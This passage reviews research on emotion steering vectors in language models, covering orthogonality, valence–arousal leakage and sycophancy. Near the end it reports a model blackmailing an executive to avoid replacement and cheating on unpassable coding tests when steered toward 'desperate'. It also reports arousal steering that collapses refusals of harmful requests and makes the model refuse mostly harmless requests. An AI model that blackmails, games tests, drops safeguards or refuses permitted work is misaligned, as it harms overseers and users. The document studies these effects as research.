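*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the common view that features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal. In its example from word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "nurse", because the gender direction overlaps with the profession direction.

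The view is right about projections. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, writes a hidden state as h = au + bv, where u and v are directions of length 1 and a and b are the amounts of each. The projection on u is then

u · h = a + b(u · v)

The last term is v's contribution to the reading for u, and it is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Svozil stresses that perpendicular directions guarantee only this. The properties could still be correlated in the data, and one could still affect the other inside the model.

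Two directions can also easily be nearly perpendicular by chance. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096-dimensional hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how this weakened earlier claims that separable concepts have perpendicular directions, since random concepts can be nearly perpendicular too. A cosine of 0.02 between valence and dominance could therefore easily be due to chance, but a cosine of 0.7 would be very unlikely to arise that way.

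Small overlaps between features can add up. Svozil estimates that if k features of similar size are active in d dimensions and their directions are random, the unwanted contribution to the reading of one feature is about √(k/d) times that feature's size. With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 16 percent.

#### Whether an angle is 90 degrees depends on how it is measured

Some researchers replace the ordinary product of two directions with the causal inner product, which takes account of how the model's word vectors vary together. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives it as

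⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how closely each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose that in the invented example each word vector is a random amount of the valence direction plus an unrelated random amount of the dominance direction, with equal spread. The causal inner product of the two directions is then zero, although their ordinary cosine is 0.7. Both values are correct, but adding (1, 0) to a hidden state still raises the ordinary dominance projection by 0.7.

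The paper applied this measure to language concepts in Qwen3-4B and found that most unrelated pairs were nearly perpendicular. The adjustment can itself produce near-right angles when there are many dimensions, so the paper treats this result cautiously and gives more weight to the exceptions.

#### Different directions can have the same effect

The angle would be more informative if a model's behaviour determined a single correct direction for each dimension. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment, then comparing the original and altered directions on 100 prompts. With ten random vectors per direction, the average difference for sentiment was 0.10 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.15 in a Qwen model, both below the paper's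 threshold of 0.2 for a meaningful effect.

If the original direction also has length 1, the altered one is 45 degrees away from it. In the example, this change would lower the cosine between valence and dominance from 0.7 to about 0.5, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to both. Two teams could therefore find valence directions that work equally well but report quite different overlaps with dominance.

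### From directions to output

Experiments on personality traits are a useful comparison because researchers have measured both the angles between trait directions and the unintended changes in the output. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" in a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.601. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on each trait. The strongest push along "nervous" raised the score for nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 and the score for carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The unintended change was 18 percent of the intended one, much less than one might expect from the cosine.

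A second pair makes the cosine look even less useful as a guide. PERSONA treats "outgoing" and "compassionate" as approximately orthogonal, and reports that changing compassion hardly affected how outgoing the model seemed. At the main layer, the strongest push raised agreeableness by 7.4 points and extraversion by 1.1. The unintended change was therefore 15 percent of the intended one, close to the 18 percent for the overlapping pair. The comparison is rough, because agreeableness was already at 91 and had little room to rise, and a change of 1.1 is within the margin of error. Still, a small unintended change may not show that two traits are independent if the intended change was also small.

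*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports a more direct test of perpendicular directions. The researchers found directions for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in two models with about 8 billion parameters. They steered the models with these directions and with versions adjusted to be exactly perpendicular to one another. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the effect of steering as the score under a positive push minus the score under a negative one.

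Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing the overlap between trait directions, by making them perpendicular, does not make the traits independent in the output. In Llama, the original openness direction raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. The perpendicular version raised openness by 2.9 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Averaged over the five traits, the largest unintended change fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral model. The text also became less fluent with the perpendicular directions.

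The result is strong evidence against relying on right angles to separate the traits, but it does not show that the models themselves mix them, because only one judge rated the replies and it may score open, friendly writers as emotionally stable too.

The texts used to derive the directions can also combine traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that warmth and sycophancy did not separate cleanly, and attributed this to texts that were meant to show one trait but showed both. E-STEER's contrasting prompts may have the same problem.

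*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in models that process text, sound and images, the layer where emotion is easiest to read is not the layer where steering works best. So even if dominance can be read cleanly at one layer, steering there may not change it cleanly.

### Leakage between perpendicular valence and arousal axes

Sun and colleagues made their valence and arousal axes exactly perpendicular, but steering toward either positive or negative valence raised arousal. They steered Llama in 12 directions, spaced 30 degrees apart in the plane of the two axes, at 45 strengths, adding the steering vector at every layer and token. Most of the prompts were everyday scenes and story openings written without emotional language. VAD-BERT, a regressor trained on EmoBank, scored the outputs.

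Without steering, the replies averaged 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the strongest steering changed these averages.

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Valence up | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Valence down | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Arousal up | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Arousal down | Negligible | −0.16 |

Pushing valence up raised arousal almost as much as pushing arousal up did. Pushing valence down changed arousal more than pushing arousal down did, and in the opposite direction.

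The two opposite valence pushes change arousal by an average of +0.36. If arousal followed valence in a straight line, their effects would cancel and the average would be zero, so most of the leakage is V-shaped. Making the axes perpendicular removes only straight-line overlap, so it can't remove the V-shaped part. A smaller part of the leakage is straight-line, since each push's effect differs from the average by about 0.14.

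The two arousal pushes also have a positive average, +0.17, perhaps because any strong push makes the text seem more excited. A lack of room at the bottom of the scale doesn't explain the average, because the unsteered replies were further from 1 than from 5.

Arousal steering causes a negligible change in average valence, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the axes control separable aspects of emotion. But the average would also stay the same if half the replies became 0.5 points more pleasant and half became 0.5 points less pleasant. A V-shaped relation between valence and arousal makes this plausible, because excited text can be very pleasant or very unpleasant. The spread of the valence scores would show whether this happened.

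### The model, its language or the scorer

Sun and colleagues attribute the leakage to language, because human ratings of words show the same V shape. *Age-Related Differences in Affective Norms for Chinese Words (AANC)* reports a similar U shape for Chinese words, so the pattern is not limited to English.

The V shape explains why both valence pushes raised arousal, but not why the upward push raised it more than twice as much. In the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, arousal rises about equally steeply on both sides, and unpleasant words are slightly more arousing overall. In other norms, pleasant words tend to be more arousing, so the difference could still come from language.

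The scorer could also have created some of the leakage. VAD-BERT was trained on ratings from people who judged all three dimensions of each sentence and agreed much less about arousal than about valence. It may have learned to give high arousal to any strongly emotional wording, including "a deeply peaceful and perfect evening". Sun and colleagues also used VADER, which scores text from a list of words, but it measures only how positive or negative the text is, so the arousal figures depend on VAD-BERT alone. They acknowledge that human ratings would be stronger evidence.

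The scorer is even less reliable on broken text, because a regressor trained on ordinary sentences may give such text almost any arousal score. The figures come from the strongest pushes, and when the researchers pushed arousal that hard elsewhere in the study, 29 to 71 percent of replies were no longer normal text.

The model itself may connect the two dimensions, so that a change in valence at one layer causes a change in arousal at later layers. Researchers could test for this by pushing along valence and measuring the arousal projection in the following layers. They could also apply pushes of equal size in random directions. If these also raised arousal scores, part of the leakage would have nothing to do with valence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) included such controls in its valence experiments and kept all the pushes weak enough for the text to remain coherent.

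Language is the most likely cause of the V shape, because the pattern appears in so many sets of human ratings. But the three causes overlap, because the model learned from human language and the scorer learned from human readers. If readers also find the steered text more exciting, the scorer is right about arousal, and the leakage is real and makes it hard to credit an effect to valence alone.

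### Different effects on sycophancy

Steering valence and steering arousal affect behaviour differently. Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, with three sets of multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. The score is the share of answers that match that opinion.

On questions about politics, the model agreed 78 percent of the time without steering. Lowering arousal reduced agreement to 61 percent, and raising arousal increased it to 84 percent. On questions about philosophy, the effect had the same direction but was small. The model agreed 69 percent of the time without steering, 65 percent at low arousal and 71 percent at high arousal.

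Changing valence had less consistent effects. Lowering it reduced agreement on the political questions from 78 to 47 percent, the largest effect in these tests. On questions about language research, where agreement started at 97 percent, lowering valence reduced it to 91 percent and raising valence reduced it to 85 percent. Agreement could hardly rise above 97 percent, so these results can't show whether either change would have raised it from a lower starting point.

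The results on political questions suggest that valence steering affects sycophancy through more than its effect on arousal. In the test of written replies, lowering valence raised arousal, and on the political questions, higher arousal made the model agree more often. If valence steering acted only through arousal, lowering valence should therefore have increased agreement, but agreement fell by 31 points. The rise in arousal may even have hidden part of the effect of valence. This reasoning assumes that lowering valence also raises arousal in multiple-choice answers, which the researchers did not measure.

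Random directions had almost no effect on sycophancy, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers describe three of their nine random controls as "in-plane", which is puzzling. If they mean the plane of valence and arousal, those controls were mixtures of the two axes and should usually have had some effect.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the axes control sycophancy better than the vectors for single emotions, which mix valence and arousal. They name disgust as the strongest single emotion, with a reduction of 11 points on the political questions, but their detailed results show larger reductions for fear (21 points) and sadness (17 points). Valence had a larger effect than all three emotions, but arousal's effect, about 18 points, was smaller than fear's. An effect of this size therefore does not show that researchers have isolated a basic dimension.

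### Changing the odds of particular words

Sun and colleagues propose that steering works partly by making some words more likely and others less likely, which they call lexical mediation. At its last step, a language model gives each possible next word a score by multiplying the final hidden state with a vector for that word. Adding a push p changes the logarithm of the odds between two words with vectors w₁ and w₂ by

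p · (w₁ − w₂)

Suppose the vector for "wonderful" is (1.5, 0) and that for "adequate" is (0.5, 0). A push of 1 along valence adds 1 to the log-odds of "wonderful" over "adequate", which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the two words were equally likely before, the model would now choose "wonderful" over "adequate" 73 percent of the time. A push of 1 along the dominance direction, (0.70, 0.71), adds 0.7 to the log-odds and doubles the odds. Steering meant to make the model more confident would therefore also make its wording more pleasant, and a reader might wrongly conclude that confidence improves the model's mood.

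Sun and colleagues suggest that steering changes behaviour by changing the odds of particular words, rather than by changing some general emotional state. A few words early in a reply can determine much of what follows, because the model continues from what it has already written. They base this account mainly on refusals, which their steering made more or less common, and allow that steering may also affect planning or attention.

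The account is less convincing for sycophancy, because the questions were multiple choice and an option that agrees with the user need not contain more pleasant or exciting words than one that disagrees. The account fits the mathematics results better. Steering hardly changed the model's success on those problems, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematical reasoning relies on emotionally neutral words and symbols. If so, E-STEER's larger effects on reasoning need another explanation, unless E-STEER changed the odds of words that matter for reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore".

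Word choice can also become part of the direction when researchers build it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the contrasting texts used to build a direction often differ in length, grammar, answer format and shared vocabulary as well as in the intended concept, so the direction may capture those differences instead. Its own method builds directions specifically to replace one word with another, such as "treasury" with "bank". A dominance direction built from confident and helpless texts could likewise include a preference for "will" over "might". Steering with this direction would raise dominance scores and change the model's answers, but the change in the answers could come from the verbs alone.

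## Ways to separate the dimensions, and descriptions that do without them

Researchers can separate valence from dominance by adjusting the directions after finding them, which takes a few lines of arithmetic, or by designing the experiment so that the dimensions vary independently, which takes far more work. They can also drop the dimensions and steer with named emotions, as Anthropic did with Claude.

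### Subtracting one direction from another

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation subtracts from one direction the part that lies along the other, so the researcher has to choose which one to keep.

In the earlier example, the valence direction (1, 0) and the dominance direction (0.70, 0.71) have a cosine of 0.7. Keeping valence fixed changes dominance to (0.70, 0.71) − 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.71), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. Keeping dominance fixed changes valence to (1, 0) − 0.7 × (0.70, 0.71) = (0.51, −0.50), or (0.71, −0.70) after rescaling.

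Both calculations produce axes at right angles, but the axes are different. The table gives the valence and dominance of the four invented texts on each pair of axes. The last column uses symmetric orthogonalisation, which adjusts both directions.

| Text about | Keeping valence | Keeping dominance | Adjusting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | 1.00, 0.42 | 0.42, 1.00 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Awe | 1.00, −2.38 | 2.38, −1.00 | 1.83, −1.83 |
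| Anger | −1.00, 2.38 | −2.38, 1.00 | −1.83, 1.83 |
| Fear | −1.00, −0.42 | −0.42, −1.00 | −0.77, −0.77 |

Gram–Schmidt keeps one axis unchanged and removes from the other any overlap with it. When it is applied to valence and dominance, anger and fear are equally unpleasant if the researcher keeps valence, but anger is more than five times as unpleasant as fear if the researcher keeps dominance. Sun and colleagues used Gram–Schmidt on their valence and arousal axes, so anyone interpreting those axes needs to know which one they kept.

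Another drawback is that the adjustment leaves little of the original direction when the two directions are close. If the original has length 1, the remainder has length 0.71 at a cosine of 0.7. At 0.96, it would have length 0.28, and rescaling it to length 1 would make any error in the estimate 3.6 times as large.

### Adjusting both directions equally

Symmetric orthogonalisation gives the same answer whichever direction comes first. The two directions in the example are 46 degrees apart, so it turns each of them outwards by 22 degrees. Valence becomes (0.93, −0.38) and dominance becomes (0.38, 0.93). For any number of directions, written as the columns of a table W, the formula is

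W (WᵀW)^(−1/2)

If the original directions have length 1, this gives the perpendicular set that is closest to them overall.

The disadvantage is that both axes now differ from the ones the researcher measured. The new valence axis is 1.30 times the old one minus 0.53 times dominance, so lower dominance makes an emotion score as more pleasant. Awe therefore scores 1.83 for valence and pride only 0.77, although both scored 1 on the original axis.

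*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies a related approach to image models, penalising overlap among all the concept directions at once. The researchers used the adjusted directions to insert single concepts into images and to remove concepts that a model was using as shortcuts.

Perpendicular directions don't necessarily have separate effects on a model's output, regardless of how they came to be perpendicular. When Bhandari and colleagues made personality directions perpendicular, most of the unintended change remained.

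### Removing valence from the scores

Researchers can instead adjust the scores, as Plisiecki did, by predicting dominance from valence and keeping the difference between the actual and predicted dominance scores. This makes the scores uncorrelated but does not make the directions perpendicular. In the four invented texts, the original valence and dominance scores are already uncorrelated, so regression would subtract nothing, while Gram–Schmidt would still subtract 0.7 of the valence direction. A regression fitted to one collection of texts may also leave the scores correlated in another.

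Regressing valence out of dominance leaves a small, noisy remainder and attributes everything the two dimensions share to valence. If some events are pleasant because the person is in control of them, removing valence also removes part of the effect of control.

### Redefining a right angle

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, keep the concept directions but change the definition of a right angle, because ordinary angles are partly arbitrary. If we doubled the first number in every word vector and halved it in every final hidden state, their dot products, and therefore the model's output, would stay the same. But the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) among the word vectors would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

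"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes that two directions should count as perpendicular if their concepts are "causally separable", meaning that each can vary independently of the other. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian do not qualify. Valence and dominance seem to qualify, since pride, awe, anger and fear cover their four combinations.

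To calculate the new angles, the researchers assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary gives little information about a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French doesn't help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption allows a family of formulas, from which they chose the causal inner product introduced earlier, uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, for simplicity.

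The method also gives each concept a separate direction for steering, Cov(γ)⁻¹v. Suppose the amounts of the example's valence and dominance directions in word vectors vary equally and independently. The steering direction is then (1, −0.98) for valence and (0, 1.40) for dominance. The dot product of the valence steering direction with the original dominance direction is 1 × 0.70 − 0.98 × 0.71, or about zero, so steering valence doesn't change the odds between words that differ only in dominance. Steering dominance likewise doesn't affect valence. Unlike Gram–Schmidt, this method doesn't require the researcher to choose which dimension to keep unchanged.

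Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts had nearly perpendicular directions. Steering the model from male to female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". With the prompt "Long live the", the strongest steering made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five.

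#### Why it may not work for valence and dominance

The assumption about random words looks wrong for valence and dominance, which correlate at 0.717 across the words that Warriner and colleagues studied. If the amounts of valence and dominance in the example's word vectors had that correlation, the causal inner product would give the two directions a cosine of −0.717 instead of zero. The push for dominance, which raised valence before the method was applied, would then lower it by about 0.72 for each unit of dominance added.

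It also applies to word vectors and the final hidden state, but researchers usually steer emotion in earlier layers, which Park, Choe and Veitch leave to future work. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) later proved that dual steering changes the intended concept while changing others as little as possible. That proof also concerns representations that directly determine the next-word probabilities.

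#### Later tests

The new right angles may be weak evidence that the dimensions are separate, because the covariance adjustment tends to spread word vectors apart, whatever they represent. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extended the method to categories such as animals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated that analysis with emotion words, with categories made of random words, and with untrained word vectors, and found near-right angles in all three cases.

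Even joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposites. In a comment replying to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, a researcher on the original work estimated the cosine between them at 0.22. The researcher also described a stricter test in which the real word vectors kept their right angles but shuffled ones did not. That result answers the charge that the angles are meaningless, but a measure on which joy and sadness point slightly the same way is still a poor guide for steering valence.

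*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the covariance adjustment helps carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the adjusted method beat the unadjusted one 50.3 percent of the time, while a fake covariance with random directions beat it 51.0 percent of the time. This doesn't refute the method, because carrying concepts between languages is a different task from separating them. But the paper also found that concept directions in hidden states lie mostly where the word vectors vary least, which is another reason to doubt that word vectors are a good guide for steering earlier layers.

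*When Language Representations Interact* found that pushes along language directions changed the odds of the next word but gave only limited control over the text the model then wrote. So a push that works as intended on single words may still have little effect on a whole reply.

### Matching the texts

All these adjustments start from directions that may already mix two dimensions. Researchers can reduce the mixing by finding the dominance direction from texts that differ in dominance but have the same valence and arousal. The earlier stories about a guard and a prisoner are an example, if people rate them as equally unpleasant.

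Matching texts on noisy valence ratings removes only part of the valence difference between groups. Suppose texts about people in control have an average valence of 6, texts about powerless people have an average of 4, and valence ratings within each group have a reliability of 0.7. A researcher picks texts from both groups that raters scored 5. Some of the texts about people in control are included only because raters happened to score them too low. The best estimate of the true valence of the chosen texts about people in control is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3, and for the other group it is 4.7. Matching has therefore shrunk the gap from 2 points to 0.6. Having new people rate the chosen texts would reveal the remaining gap.

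Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated their texts from a grammar, which gave them more control over the content. They labelled every sentence for sentiment, tense, topic and voice (active or passive), and could set how strongly two of these labels were correlated. They then trained sparse autoencoders and linear probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden states of two small models.

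The probes identified concepts consistently until the correlation between concepts in the training sentences exceeded 0.5, then got worse. Valence and dominance are more closely correlated than that in the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, so matching texts to reduce the correlation could improve the probes. Even with good texts, steering the main autoencoder feature for a concept often changed several others, although most features responded to only one concept.

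### Testing every push against every score

A researcher can find such side effects by scoring the model's replies on all three dimensions after every push. Suppose the researcher has derived a direction for each dimension from matched texts. The model answers 400 neutral prompts without steering, then again with a push up and a push down along each direction, all weak enough to keep the text coherent. People score the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which push produced them. Different people score each dimension, so one person's overall impression can't affect all three scores.

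The upward pushes might give these invented results:

| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal | Change in dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence up | +0.80 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Arousal up | 0.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Dominance up | +0.48 | +0.06 | +0.54 |

Here the arousal push changes arousal with little effect on the other two dimensions, but the dominance push raises valence almost as much as dominance. If a study reported only each push's effect on its target dimension, all three pushes would look successful.

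If the dimensions were separate, the figures on the diagonal would be large and the other six would be close to zero. To show that they are close to zero, the researcher should choose a limit in advance, such as 0.10 points, and check that the whole margin of error stays within it, rather than rely on a lack of statistical significance. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing two sets of 400 replies gives a margin of about 0.07.

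The results for pushing valence down need their own table, because Sun and colleagues found that arousal rose whether they pushed valence up or down. A single figure based on the difference between the two pushes would hide most of the rise in arousal.

The researcher can also use the table to design a better push. In the invented results, subtracting 0.6 of the valence push from the dominance push changes valence by 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0 and arousal by 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0, while dominance still rises by 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30. This corrects the effects on the text directly, whatever the angles between the directions. It works only if the effects of the pushes are additive, so the researcher would have to test the combined push on new prompts. Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between the features they steered, which is mildly encouraging.

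#### Combining the pushes

To find out which dimension affects performance, the researcher can steer the model toward each of the eight combinations of high and low valence, arousal and dominance while it solves problems. If dominance itself helps, the model should solve more problems with high dominance than with low at both levels of valence and both levels of arousal, and the improvement should remain with the corrected push. If it disappears, pleasantness is a more likely explanation.

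The combinations can differ in length as well as in emotion. If the valence and dominance directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.7, raising both gives a push of length 1.84, while raising dominance and lowering valence gives one of length 0.77. The longer push may damage the model's reasoning more, whatever emotion it adds. Random pushes of the same lengths would help check this, but random directions may disrupt models less than meaningful ones do, so pushes along unrelated concepts would be a useful second control.

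The full design is expensive because it needs human ratings, thousands of replies, and texts with uncommon combinations such as pleasant helplessness. A cheaper version would use a regressor for most of the scoring and human raters for a sample, especially for dominance.

### Steering with named emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided having to separate the axes by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for particular emotions. In the preference experiment described earlier, being trusted with something important was among the model's favourite activities, with an Elo rating of 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Steering with "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful"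 and 15 percent with "hostile".

They tested 35 vectors in this way. Before steering, they had measured how strongly each emotion's projection correlated with the model's preferences. These correlations closely predicted the effects of steering (r = 0.85). Steering towards pleasant emotions generally made activities more attractive to the model, so valence summarises the results of this experiment well.

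They also steered an early snapshot of the model in a blackmail test, using steering vectors a twentieth as long as the average hidden state. In the test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
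| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate", and about 70 percent of the time when steered strongly towards it. In some cases, they saw no sign of emotion in the text, and the reasoning seemed composed. Scoring only the text for valence, arousal and dominance there would have missed the change that led to the cheating.

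### Whether similar emotions have similar effects

Comparing emotions with similar VAD coordinates is a better test of whether named emotions add anything to VAD than comparing "desperate" with "calm", which probably differ on all three dimensions. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and high in arousal, and both usually involve a lack of control. Yet steering away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" made it more common. When steered away from "nervous", the model seemed confident and expressed few moral doubts.

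This is the best evidence in the study that VAD leaves out something important, but it isn't conclusive. Sofroniew and colleagues did not match the two emotions on human ratings, and they tested only one kind of scenario. The two vectors could also differ in dominance.

The other results are easier to reconcile with VAD. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the results. But valence and arousal together might, if blackmail becomes more likely when an emotion is both unpleasant and high in arousal. "Desperate" fits that description, while "happy", "sad" and "calm" do not.

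"Angry" fits it too, and a mild push towards anger did increase blackmail. A stronger push reduced the measured rate, but only because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage, which was arguably no better. Neither VAD nor the word "angry" would have predicted this, and someone had to read the replies to find it.

### Choosing between axes and names

The vectors for named emotions overlap too, so an effect of "desperate" could partly belong to "panicked" or "trapped". With 171 emotions, there are 14,535 pairs to separate, compared with three pairs of VAD dimensions. The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may represent time pressure or financial trouble as well as a feeling.

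The axes are also a better summary. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training increased the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and decreased that of vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful". They described the overall pattern as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal, which is much easier to understand than a list of 171 changes. We can also use this pattern to predict how emotions that aren't on the list would change.

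Sun and colleagues argue that the axes can also be reused to control models, because the same two directions affected several behaviours. At the strongest setting, raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 percent. Lowering it increased refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests from 20 to 86 percent. Steering this strongly often produced broken text, so the figures probably overstate how precisely arousal controls refusal. Still, a researcher who had tested only named emotions might not have noticed what those emotions had in common.

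Valence and arousal are often enough to describe the general tone of a model's output or to compare models. A named emotion can be more informative for predicting a particular behaviour, as the blackmail results suggest. Adding a fourth dimension such as unpredictability, or using appraisals, would be a compromise between three axes and 171 named emotions.

Researchers could test whether the three dimensions are enough to explain the effect of each emotion vector by splitting the vector into the part that the VAD directions can reproduce and the part that they can't, then steering with each part at the same strength. The dimensions would be enough to explain the effect of "desperate" if its VAD part caused most of the blackmail, but not if the remainder did, however well the dimensions were separated.
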